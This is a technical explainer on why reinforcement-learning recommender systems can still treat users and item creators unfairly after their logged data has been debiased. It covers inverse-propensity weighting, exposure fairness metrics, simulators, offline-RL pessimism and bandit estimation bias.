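# How reinforcement-learning recommender systems become unfair after their training data has been cleaned

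## Reinforcement-learning recommenders and what cleaning the data does

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, songs, job openings or advertisements, each user of a service sees. Many recommenders only estimate how likely a user is to click on or enjoy each item, then show the items with the highest estimates first. A reinforcement learning (RL) recommender tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to earn more reward over time. This suits a company that cares whether people return next week as well as what they click next.

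Both kinds of system learn from records of past behaviour. These records are lopsided because people can react only to what an earlier system showed them, and they mostly rate things they expected to like. Statisticians have good methods for correcting such records, but even after engineers apply them, an RL recommender can still treat its users, or the people who make the items, unfairly. The methods correct the evidence about what people like, but they don't change the goal the system uses that evidence to pursue.

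### A video app as a decision process

Researchers usually write recommendation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes one from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app that returns six videos each time a user requests more. The state is what the system knows at that moment, which includes the user's age, gender and location, their recent behaviour, the context of the request and the features of the candidate videos. The action is a set of eight weights, each between 0 and 4. Eight other models have already predicted how the user will respond to every candidate (watch time, likes, follows, comments and so on), and the weights set how much each prediction counts. The app then returns the six videos with the highest weighted totals.

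The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps the state to the action. The user's response determines the reward, which here is the number of seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. The transition adds those six videos to the user's history, so the next request starts from a different state that the recommendation helped to create.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. In the form that Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems*, use, with slightly different symbols, the objective is

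$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the expectation averages over everything that may happen under policy $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. At $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward matters. Kuaishou's engineers wanted people to come back sooner, so they also treated the time until a user's next visit as a cost and minimised its discounted sum over sessions, with $\gamma=0.95$. At that rate a delay fourteen sessions ahead weighs about half as much as the present one, since $0.95^{14}\approx0.49$.

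The objective sums viewing time across users, so a thousand seconds from one person count as much as a hundred seconds from each of ten people. It does not account for whose videos were watched. Cai and colleagues encountered a similar problem among users. Highly active users return much sooner than others and have different habits, so the team trained separate policies for high-activity and low-activity users to keep the highly active group from dominating the learning.

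There is some disagreement about how common such systems are. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call RL methods largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. The biggest video services look like exceptions. Kuaishou launched its retention policy in full, and after about 100 days users were opening the app 0.45% more often than under the older tuning method. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, report that YouTube put an RL ranking system on its watch page and then on its Home and Shorts pages. The system's action is an ordering of the candidate videos, and its main reward is a measure of how satisfied people are with what they watch.

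The label "reinforcement learning" (RL) also covers different aims. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes RL in Kuaishou's apps with a learned score as the reward, and reports watch-time gains of 0.21% in the main app and 0.71% in the Lite version. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) argue that OneRec and similar deployments align the recommender with its scoring model and do not optimise long-term reward.

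### Biased logs and inverse-propensity weighting

A log of past interactions can be biased in several ways. Selection bias means that the observed ratings are not a representative sample of all the ratings people would give. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) traces it both to users, who tend to watch and rate films they like, and to the systems, which show the advertisements they predict will work. Position bias comes from where items appear on the page. If 60% of users look at the first slot and 10% at the sixth, a video that half of the people who see it would click gets clicks from 30% of users in the first slot and 5% in the sixth. Popularity bias builds on both. Items that are already popular receive more exposure and gather more interactions, so the next model scores them as more relevant and recommends them more than users' preferences justify.

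The standard remedy for selection bias is to weight each observation by the inverse of its propensity, which is the probability that it enters the log. Suppose 20 of 100 users like a film. Those who like it rate it with probability 0.8, and the other 80 rate it with probability 0.1. On average, the log will contain 16 likes and 8 dislikes, so a naive count would give an estimate of 67% for the share of users who like the film. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each like as 1/0.8 = 1.25 users and each dislike as 1/0.1 = 10 users. The weighted totals are 20 likes and 80 dislikes, which gives the correct share of 20%.

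Schnabel and colleagues give the general form. Let $\delta_{u,i}$ be the quantity of interest for user $u$ and item $i$, for example the error of a predicted rating, and let $P_{u,i}$ be the propensity. With $U$ users and $I$ items, the estimator is

$$\hat R_{\text{IPS}}=\frac{1}{U\cdot I}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}}\frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

Each pair appears in the sum with probability $P_{u,i}$ and contributes $\delta_{u,i}/P_{u,i}$ when it does. Its expected contribution is therefore $\delta_{u,i}$, so the expected value of the estimate equals the true average over all pairs.

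The gains can be large. Using a public set of song ratings from Yahoo, the team trained one model with weights and one without on songs that listeners had picked themselves, then tested both on songs drawn at random. The mean squared error was 0.989 with weights and 1.891 without. On a smaller data set from coat shoppers, the improvement was modest, with errors of 1.093 and 1.202.

The method requires every propensity to be above zero, because no weight could recover the opinions of users who had no chance of ever rating the film. The propensities must also be accurate. If an analyst took the dislikers' propensity to be 0.2 instead of 0.1, the 8 dislikes would stand for only 40 people, and it would seem that a third of the audience liked the film. Even with the correct propensity, the estimate varies a lot by chance because each dislike stands for ten people. If users rate independently,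 the estimated number of dislikers averages 80 but has a standard deviation of about 27.

Sequences make the last problem worse. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that the probability with which an old policy chose an action, given the recorded history, is mathematically the same as a propensity. To evaluate a new policy on an old log, one therefore weights each sequence by the product of the ratios of new to old probabilities at every step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of five successive recommendations, that sequence gets a weight of 32. Matveev and colleagues cap the number of ratios they multiply during training to limit the noise. They also note that the estimate is unbiased only when the old policy's probabilities are known and the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.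 In practice, engineers usually have to estimate those probabilities, which reintroduces some bias.

Even when every condition holds, cleaning the data only improves the estimate of reward. This helps a learner find the policy that maximises $J$ more exactly, but whether that policy is fair depends on what fairness requires.

### Fairness for items and for users

Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, distinguish bias from fairness, two terms that are often used interchangeably. They use "bias" for the fact that a system's data, measurements or outputs deviate systematically from a target, and "fairness" for a moral, legal or ethical judgement about how the system treats people. Some biases cause no unfairness, and engineers sometimes introduce one bias deliberately to correct another.

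Item-side fairness concerns the items and their creators, and in particular their exposure, meaning how often and how prominently the system shows them. User-side fairness concerns whether different groups of users receive recommendations of similar quality. For a group of items $G_j$, De Pasquale and colleagues define exposure as

$$\text{Exposure}(G_j)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\sum_{k}v(k)\,\mathbb{1}\big[\text{item at rank }k\text{ for user }u\text{ is in }G_j\big]$$

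where $|U|$ is the number of users and $v(k)$ is the probability that a user looks at rank $k$. The simplest comparison of two groups is the absolute difference

$$\Delta=\big|\text{Exposure}(G_1)-\text{Exposure}(G_2)\big|$$

If one group holds many more items than the other, it makes sense to divide each exposure by the number of items first. For concentration across single items, with $e_i$ as the exposure of item $i$ and $n$ items in all, the usual measure is the Gini coefficient:

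$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|e_i-e_j|}{2n\sum_{i}e_i}$$

It is 0 when all items receive the same exposure and $(n-1)/n$ when one item receives everything.

The same tutorial gives a numerical example of this. A platform has 210 users in three groups of 100, 100 and 10, and shows each user one item from one of three creators. Creator 1 has a relevance of 0.9 for both large groups and 0.2 for the small one. Creator 2 has a relevance of 0.1 for the first large group, 0.4 for the second and 0.9 for the small one. Creator 3 has a relevance of 0 for both large groups and 0.1 for the small one. The table compares three ways of dividing the 210 slots among the creators, each of which maximizes total relevance under its own rule.

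| Rule | Share of exposure (Creators 1 / 2 / 3) | Gini | Total relevance | Average relevance, large groups | Average relevance, small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise relevance | 95% / 5% / 0% | 0.63 | 189 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Equal exposure | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0 | 96 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 75% / 24% / 0.4% | 0.50 | 168 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the user side is perfectly even, while the item-side Gini is close to its maximum of 0.67. Equal exposure removes the inequality between creators, but it halves relevance and gives a third of all slots to a creator whom almost nobody wants to watch.

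Equal exposure is only one view of fairness. Another is that exposure should be proportional to merit, so that an item twice as relevant gets about twice the exposure. On that view the first row is still unfair, because Creator 2 supplies 24% of the total relevance and gets 5% of the views. But merit is usually measured from behaviour that past exposure shaped, and De Pasquale and colleagues observe that a platform may have good reason to keep a low-demand creator who is the only one presenting a particular viewpoint. They also distinguish fairness at every recommendation from fairness over a longer period, which a system can achieve by making up for a shortfall in exposure later.

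### What an "unbiased environment" can mean

The training environment supplies the responses to the policy's recommendations during training. It can be a fixed log, live users, or a simulator, which engineers may build from corrected data. Cai and colleagues, for instance, tested their method in a simulator built on a public log that they call unbiased. "Unbiased" can mean that the data is a fair sample, that the simulated responses are accurate, or that the groups in question are equal in quality or interest. These properties are separate, and a policy can still be unfair when any of them holds.

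Inverse-propensity weighting aims to produce a fair sample. Suppose it succeeds, and the corrected data show that 20% of users like film A and 19% like film B. If the system can't tell which users like which film, and a like is the only reward, $J$ is highest when every user sees film A. Film B then disappears except in occasional trials, because of a difference of one percentage point. Exposure in proportion to merit would have given it 49% of the views.

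This remains true even when the responses are accurate. In the three-creator example, the relevance scores are assumed to be exact, yet the reward-maximising policy still gives 95% of the exposure to Creator 1. De Pasquale and colleagues point out more generally that perfectly predicting what users want does not guarantee a fair allocation, because a ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility.

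Equality between groups is a weak guarantee on the item side. If ten items are equally good for every user, every way of dividing exposure among them earns the same reward, from an even split to giving everything to one item, which would mean a Gini of 0.9. Which division the training produces depends on details such as how the algorithm breaks ties.

A recommender can also be unfair to users when its state does not reveal their tastes. Suppose 90 users click comedies with probability 0.9 and documentaries with probability 0.1, while 10 users have the reverse tastes, and both groups are equally interested in the app. If the state does not reveal which group a user belongs to, showing everyone comedies earns an average of 0.82 clicks per recommendation, and showing everyone documentaries earns 0.18. The policy that maximises reward therefore shows everyone comedies, which the larger group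 clicks with probability 0.9 and the smaller group with probability 0.1. A richer state would fix the problem in this case, because the policy could show each group what it prefers, but more or cleaner data with the same state would not.

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, helps to sort these failures by origin. It defines a biased system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and it names three sources of bias. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and attitudes. Technical bias comes from technical constraints and design decisions. Emergent bias arises only once a system is in use, for example when its users change or differ from those its designers had in mind.

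Weighting corrects how a log was sampled, so it corrects only part of the first two. If employers on a job site really click less often on women's profiles, a perfectly corrected log will still contain that pattern, and a policy rewarded for clicks will act on it. Ekstrand and colleagues describe this as a gap between the observable world and the world as it would be without illegitimate discrimination; propensity weights can recover only the observable one. The missing information in the comedy example and the arbitrary choice among ten equal items are technical, but they arise in the policy and its training, so weighting the log does not correct them.

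Emergent bias is the hardest kind for data cleaning to remove, because it depends on events after the log ends. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) notes that work on selection bias usually assumes a stable relation between users, items and ratings. An RL recommender makes that assumption less reliable, because its actions change the user's state and may change the user's tastes. It also makes design and use harder to separate. Wu and colleagues describe YouTube's ranking system as training continuously on the past few days of user behaviour, which creates a feedback loop in which yesterday's recommendations affect today's training data. Membership of the groups that a fairness rule is meant to protect may also change. In *Recommendation Fairness*, Zhang and Wang (2021) note that popular items can become unpopular, and unpopular items popular, while the system runs.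 They warn that enforcing a fixed fairness criterion at every step can make the unfairness worse.

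## The training environment: simulators and fixed logs

An RL recommender learns by trial and error, so training it on a live service exposes real users to its mistakes. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020) note in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation* that a learner will almost inevitably recommend some disliked items at first. Live trials are also slow and expensive, and most researchers have no platform to run them on. A few large services, such as YouTube, train on fresh traffic, but most developers use either a simulator, which generates an artificial click or skip for each recommendation, or a fixed log of past user interactions. Training on a fixed log, with no new trials, is called offline RL.

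Researchers also test policies on simulators and logs. In *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2022) found 39 papers on RL for sequential recommendation at major conferences between January 2017 and October 2022. Of these, 15 relied on live or simulated users and 24 tested policies on logs. In 22 of the 24, the only test was whether the policy gave a high rank to the item that the user chose next. That test rewards a policy for imitating the system that produced the logs, and it can't measure how a recommendation changes what the user does later.

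### Correcting the ratings behind a simulator

Huang and colleagues' simulator, SOFA, starts from a log of ratings. Most users have rated few items, so it predicts the missing ratings with matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match well. The team weighted each logged rating by its inverse propensity when fitting this model. A simulated user clicks on a recommended item if its predicted rating is above 3 out of 5, and otherwise skips it. The policy receives a reward of 1 for a click and -2 for a skip, and every session lasts ten recommendations.

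To find out whether the correction helped, the team trained two policies with the same network and algorithm, one in SOFA and the other in an identical simulator without the weights. They then tested both policies in a third simulator, which they built from ratings of randomly chosen items. These random ratings were sparse (ten songs per listener in the Yahoo data), so the team tried two approaches, restricting the policy to items the user had rated and predicting the missing ratings from the random ones.

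The Yahoo log was strongly biased. Fives made up 24.6% of the ratings for songs that listeners had picked themselves, but only 2.6% of those for random songs. The simulator predicted clicks and skips correctly in 89% of cases with the weights and 76% without them. During training, the policy in the uncorrected simulator collected more clicks because its simulated users clicked too readily. In the third simulator, the policy from SOFA did better, except in the version of the Yahoo test that allowed only songs the listener had rated, where the two policies hardly differed. On the coat-shopping data, the SOFA policy did better in both versions, even though the weights had not improved the prediction of clicks (82.7% correct with them, 83.0% without).

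Correction can also do harm. Huang and colleagues generated artificial logs with different strengths of bias. SOFA produced the better policy when the bias was strong, but when it was weak, SOFA's policy was about as good over five recommendations and worse over ten. They suggest that inverse-propensity weights are noisy and can give a few low ratings too much influence, making the simulated users too hard to please.

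All of these comparisons count total clicks. The team did not measure how clicks were spread across user groups or how exposure was spread across items, so the results do not show whether the correction makes a policy fairer.

### Fully observed and randomly exposed data

Another approach is to collect data that needs less correction. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *KuaiRec*, a table of real responses from 1,411 Kuaishou users to 3,327 videos that covers 99.6% of all user-video pairs. They chose users and videos that already had many viewings in common, then spent 15 days inserting the missing videos into those users' feeds. The remaining pairs are missing because some users had blocked certain creators. A simulator built on this table can look up almost every response instead of predicting it.

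The team also tested how much gaps in the table matter by hiding parts of it and comparing eight conversational recommenders, which can ask users questions before recommending anything. When each simulated user liked several videos, the ranking of the eight methods depended on how much of the table was visible, even if the hidden entries were chosen at random. The rankings shifted more sharply when the visible entries favoured popular or well-liked videos. Filling the gaps with predictions only partly solved the problem.

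The users in KuaiRec's complete table may not be representative of Kuaishou's wider population. They each watched 3,327 videos in about two months, or more than 50 a day, and the team acknowledges that such density introduces popularity bias. The team compared the two groups on six features, including age and location, and found no statistically significant differences. However, two of the six tests came close to the 5% threshold, and none of the features measured how heavily people used the app.

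*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) used random exposure instead. For about two weeks, Kuaishou replaced some of its recommendations with videos drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. This produced 1,186,059 random showings to 27,285 people. A video's past popularity did not affect who saw it, which removes the bias that inverse-propensity weights are meant to correct.

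The data probably over-represents the app's most active users. The team started with more than 200,000 people and kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos, fewer than one in seven. Each request for recommendations had the same chance of including a random video, so heavy users were more likely to reach ten. The data is still a fair sample of how the people who were kept respond to the videos in the pool.

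### What a simulator still has to assume

Even perfect ratings do not determine what a user will do. Under SOFA's rule, a simulated user is as likely to click on an item with a predicted rating of 3.1 as on one with a 5. The simulated user never clicks on an item rated 3, even if the real user gives a 3 to things they are happy to watch. If one group rates more strictly than another, its members will seem harder to please in the simulator, however accurate their ratings are.

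The rule for ending a session also affects which policy is best. Let $c$ be 1 for a click and 0 for a skip. SOFA's reward is then $3c-2$. The $-2$ is harmless if every session lasts ten recommendations, because it adds up to the same amount under every policy. The best policy is then the one that earns the most clicks, with earlier clicks counting more because of discounting. But if users could leave early, a user who clicks half the time would bring an average reward of $3\times0.5-2=-0.5$ per recommendation, and the policy would gain by driving that user away. The same would hold for anyone who clicks less than two thirds of the time, so the policy could learn to drive away the users it serves worst.

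Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2024) built *SARDINE*, a simulator in which researchers can vary such assumptions one at a time. In one setting, users get bored, and several RL policies beat an "oracle" that always shows the most relevant items. In another, each click also pulls the user's tastes towards the clicked item. When this pull was strong enough, no RL policy beat the oracle, and the policies' ranking also depended on the strength of the pull. The team recommends testing policies under many assumptions, and warns that success in a simulator does not guarantee success on a live service.

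There may also be too little data about small groups. In KuaiRand, each video was shown at random about 156 times on average. If a video's true click rate is 40%, an estimate from 156 independent showings has a standard error of about four percentage points. A group that makes up 1% of users would contribute fewer than two showings per video, too few to estimate how the group responds to a single video. Engineers can add data from similar videos or other users, but the simulated members of the group will then behave partly like everyone else.

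Finally, the population in these simulators is fixed. SOFA's ratings never change, no user quits the service for good, and no creator gives up for lack of viewers. A policy that gives a creator no exposure is therefore not penalized for it during training, and dissatisfied users come back for every new session.

### Language models as simulated users

Developers increasingly use language models to simulate users. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) describes simulators that generate training data for RL recommenders or supply feedback on their recommendations. These simulators can respond to items that nobody has rated, and developers can give each simulated user an age, a job and a set of interests. But according to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), they accept recommendations unrealistically often and favour popular items. SOFA's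 weights are meant to remove these same two distortions from a log, so a team that has cleaned its data could reintroduce both through the simulator.

Simulated users seem to match some groups of people better than others, although the clearest test comes from customer service. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent's success rate with people and with simulated users on retail tasks such as returning an order. Averaged across six levels of task difficulty, the gap between the two rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 each for Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English.

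The team compared every group with the same simulated users, who had no assigned dialect or nationality. The experiment therefore measures how poorly a generic simulated user stands in for different people, not how well a model can imitate a particular group when asked to. *SAGE* (2025) warns that a model assigned a minority identity may fall back on stereotypes, and that models left to invent users may produce too few from minority groups.

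The models in Seshadri and colleagues' main comparison date from 2024, but newer models may not simulate users better. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people and finds that more capable models are not always more faithful simulators.

A test closer to recommendation gave milder results. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), three language models described listeners' musical tastes, and each listener rated the descriptions of their own. Women gave slightly lower ratings than men, by 0.07 to 0.16 standard deviations depending on the model, and older listeners gave higher ratings than younger ones. Having mainstream taste made no clear difference. The experiment tested profiles that a simulator might start from, but it did not test the choices a simulated listener would then make.

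Simulated users also lose interest too rarely, which affects when a simulated session ends. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the history so far and compared its next message with what the customer actually wrote. For customers who eventually paid, the real and simulated messages were about equally close to a purchase. For those who did not pay, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model it could lose interest cut the average error to about a fifth, but mostly by making it too reluctant when simulating customers who went on to pay. The model still did not predict which customers would lose interest. If simulated users of a recommender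 also resist too little, a policy trained on them would underestimate the risk of losing the people most likely to leave.

### Why offline RL favours what the log shows often

Offline RL doesn't need a hand-built simulator, but it has to estimate the value of recommendations that the log rarely or never contains. In their review of evaluation methods, Deffayet and colleagues explain that this is dangerous because, even if every estimate is correct on average, some will be too high by chance, and a policy that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick one of those. RL can make the error worse because it uses the estimated value of one state to calculate the value of the state before it.

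The usual remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,p(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r(s,a)$ is the estimated reward for recommending item $a$ in state $s$, $p(s,a)$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose item A has an estimated reward of 0.60 from 400 showings, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and item B has an estimate of 0.65 from 25 showings, with an uncertainty of 0.20. Each item's score is its estimate minus $\lambda$ times its uncertainty. With $\lambda=1$, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.45, so A ranks higher despite its lower estimate. B would rank higher only if $\lambda$ were below one third.

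The uncertainties in this example equal $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of showings. If B's estimate stayed at 0.65, B would need more than 100 showings to overtake A. A fixed log can't provide more showings, and neither can inverse-propensity weighting. Weighting may make B's estimate correct on average, but the estimate is still based on 25 showings. Random exposure helps more because all items then receive roughly the same number of showings, so uncertainty no longer depends on past popularity.

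Pessimism does come with a guarantee, but the guarantee concerns reward. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, state it for MOPO, a widely used pessimistic method. If the penalty is large enough to cover the errors in the estimates, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \eta(\pi^*)-2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi^*)$$

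where $\eta$ is a policy's true average reward, $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy, and $\epsilon(\pi^*)$ is the average uncertainty of the recommendations that $\pi^*$ would make. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the best policy would recommend many items that the log rarely shows.

### DORL's entropy term

The "Matthew effect" in that title is the tendency of the rich to get richer. To measure it, Gao and colleagues calculated the share of a policy's recommendations that came from the largest video categories, which together hold 80% of the items in the training data. As they increased $\lambda$ on the KuaiRec data, both MOPO's average reward per recommendation and the share from these categories rose.

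Their remedy, DORL, keeps the penalty for uncertainty and adds a term for how varied the old system's recommendations were in a given state:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda_1P_U(s,a)+\lambda_2P_E(s),\qquad P_E(s)=H\big(\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s)\big)-\log|A|$$

$P_U$ is the uncertainty penalty, $\pi_\beta$ is the old system's policy, $|A|$ is the number of items, and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the old system showed all items equally often. To estimate the entropy, the team searched the log for every place where the same few items had appeared in a row, in any order, and counted which items came next. With four items shown equally often, $P_E=0$. If one item made up 97% of the showings and the other three 1% each, $P_E\approx-1.22$.

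The entropy term depends on the state, not on the item chosen. In the earlier example, A and B would receive the same $P_E$, so A would still lead by 0.10 at that step. B could win only if showing it led to later states in which the log was more varied. DORL therefore rewards a policy for reaching such states, but it doesn't directly raise the reward for items that were rarely shown.

Gao and colleagues trained policies on ordinary Kuaishou logs, with rewards from a learned model of users. They tested the policies on responses from KuaiRec's complete table and from a table they had filled in using KuaiRand's random showings. They had found that users of Kuaishou and the music service Last.fm were generally less likely to return the next day after seeing more repetition, even among people with similar activity levels. They therefore ended a test session as soon as a policy repeated a category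 from the previous four recommendations. Otherwise, the session ended after 30 recommendations.

The table compares DORL with MOPO and with two versions that had no penalty, one of which used inverse-propensity weights. Total reward is per session, and the figures are averages over all of training.

| Data | Method | Total reward | Reward per recommendation | Session length | Share from dominant categories |
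|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | No penalty | 12.0 | 0.77 | 15.6 | 36% |
| KuaiRec | Inverse-propensity weights | 12.8 | 0.77 | 16.7 | 22% |
| KuaiRec | MOPO | 11.4 | 0.89 | 12.8 | 48% |
| KuaiRec | DORL | 20.5 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 38% |
| KuaiRand | No penalty | 10.9 | 0.43 | 25.3 | 31% |
| KuaiRand | Inverse-propensity weights | 3.6 | 0.22 | 16.8 | 20% |
| KuaiRand | MOPO | 10.9 | 0.44 | 25.0 | 34% |
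| KuaiRand | DORL | 11.9 | 0.43 | 27.6 | 30% |

On KuaiRec, pessimism raised the share from dominant categories to 48%, compared with 36% without any penalty, and DORL lowered it to 38%. On KuaiRand, the differences between these three methods were small compared with the variation in the results. Inverse-propensity weights gave the lowest concentration on both data sets, but on KuaiRand they reduced the reward by about two thirds.

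The measure is also limited as evidence about fairness because it tracks categories. A policy could score well while showing everyone the same few creators within each category. The figures show that pessimism shifts exposure towards large categories, but not that those categories end up with more than their proportional share. The dominant categories make up 80% of the items in the training data, and all the shares in the table are well below that.

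DORL's advantage in total reward comes from longer sessions, since its reward per recommendation is no higher than that of the version without a penalty. That advantage therefore depends on the assumption that repetition makes people leave. Gao and colleagues varied the quitting rule's window, which is the number of past recommendations it covers. DORL beat every other method when the window was longer than three, but other methods that used a learned user model could beat it when the window was one.

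## How choosing its own data misleads the learner

A recommender that learns from live users doesn't depend on an old log or a simulated audience. However, it gets responses only to the items it shows, so its choices determine what it can learn. This is enough to produce wrong estimates and very unequal exposure, even if all items are equally good and the system starts with no biased data.

### Two equal items

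The simplest model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the situation of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, the learner shows one item and sees the reward for that item only. This is RL with a single state, so a recommendation can't change what users do later. The learner has to balance exploration (showing items to learn more about their rewards) against exploitation (showing whatever looks best so far). Researchers call a learner that only exploits "greedy".

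Suppose items A and B each have a click probability of 0.5. A greedy learner shows each item once, then shows the one with more clicks again, choosing either with equal probability if they tie. It estimates an item's click probability as its clicks divided by its showings. The first two showings have four equally likely outcomes.

| A's first showing | B's first showing | Third showing goes to | Average final estimate for A |
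|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Click | A or B, equally often | 0.875 |
| Click | No click | A | 0.75 |
| No click | Click | B | 0 |
| No click | No click | A or B, equally often | 0.125 |

In the first row, A has an even chance of getting the third showing. If it does, its estimate ends at 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75. Otherwise its estimate stays at 1, so the average for the row is 0.875. In the second row, A always gets the third showing, so the average is 0.75. In the third row, A's estimate stays at 0. In the fourth, A has an even chance of another showing, which would raise its estimate to 0.25 on average, so the average for the row is 0.125. The mean of the four rows is 0.4375, which is below the true value of 0.5. By symmetry, the same is true of B.

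The estimate is too low because the learner rechecks lucky results more often than unlucky ones. A gets the third showing three times in four after a click but only one time in four after a failure. If a coin toss decided the third showing, the average estimate would be exactly 0.5.

A learner that stays greedy can permanently stop showing an item. If A gets no click and B gets one, B's average can fall but never reach zero, so the learner never shows A again. If neither gets a click, the next item to get one excludes the other in the same way. The learner therefore permanently stops showing one of two equally good items in at least three runs out of four.

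### When estimates are too low and when they are too high

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general version of this result. Let $\mu_k$ be the true average reward of item $k$ and $\hat\mu_k(T)$ its observed average after a fixed number of rounds $T$. Then for every item

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k(T)]\le\mu_k$$

if the learner's rule meets two conditions. Under "Exploit", if the rule would pick an item, it would still pick that item if its average were higher and everything else were the same. Under "Independence of Irrelevant Options", when the rule does not pick an item, that item's results have no influence on which other item it picks. The two sides are equal only if an item's number of showings does not depend on its own results.

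Many standard rules meet these conditions, including some that explore deliberately. The $\varepsilon$-greedy rule shows a random item with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules add a bonus to each item's estimate, and the bonus shrinks as the item is shown more often. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each item from the learner's current beliefs and shows the item with the highest draw. In simulations with two items whose average rewards were 1.0 and 0.75, Nie and colleagues found that greedy estimates were too low by 0.32 after 16 rounds and still by 0.20 after 1,000.

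Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, warn that this theorem could mislead practitioners, because it applies only to an item and a stopping time fixed in advance. They give a formula for the bias of a fixed item that also allows the stopping time to depend on the data:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k-\mu_k]=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_k,N_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]}$$

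where $N_k$ is the item's number of showings. In the two-item example, A gets 1.5 showings on average and the covariance is 0.09375, so the bias is −0.0625, as the table implies. The covariance is positive because better results bring more showings.

Deciding when to stop a test based on its results can reverse the sign of the bias, making estimates too high. Suppose a platform tests a new video with a click probability of 0.5 and stops at the first click. Good results then lead to fewer showings, and the average estimate is about 0.69. Choosing which item to study after seeing the results also pushes estimates up. If items A and B both have a click probability of 0.5, and an analyst shows each once and reports the average of the leader, the expected estimate is 0.75, because the leader has a click unless both items failed.

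All three effects can occur in a recommender. A creator whose first video happens to do badly gets few further showings, so the system tends to underrate the creator's work. Ending a trial as soon as a video does well makes the system overrate the video, while ending it as soon as the video does badly makes the system underrate it. The scores of the highest-scoring videos also tend to be too high, because luck helped some of them reach the top. When these effects combine, the resulting estimate can be too high or too low. Shin and colleagues proved that one UCB rule, which explores, stops and then reports the item it has shown most, overestimates that item on average.

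Because of these errors, an auditor who judges an item's merit by its observed click rate may conclude that a lucky item deserves its exposure and that an unlucky one deserves to be neglected.

Inverse-propensity weighting can remove the bias, but it usually makes the estimates noisier. In Nie and colleagues' tests with $\varepsilon$-greedy data, weighting raised the mean squared error to between 2.4 and 4 times that of the plain average. Their own method, which models how the learner chose each item, removed most of the bias and usually reduced the error substantially. However, it requires knowing the selection rule and adding randomness during data collection.

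### Accounting for what the user was shown

A recommender makes a different mistake if it treats an item that a user never saw as one the user rejected. To avoid this, Çapan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Choice Model for Eliminating Feedback Loops*, model each choice as a choice from a limited set. If the system shows the set $C$, the probability that the user picks option $k$ is

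$$p(k\mid C)=\frac{\theta_k}{\sum_{j\in C}\theta_j}$$

where $\theta_k$ is the probability that the user would pick $k$ if every option were available.

Suppose there are three options and the system initially expects each $\theta$ to be one third. It shows only options 1 and 2, and the user picks option 1 ten times and option 2 five times. A model that ignores which options were shown lowers its estimate for option 3 to 1/18, while a model that conditions on the options shown keeps it at one third, because none of those choices involved option 3. Çapan and colleagues prove that the same is true of any option the system has never shown, including a newly added one.

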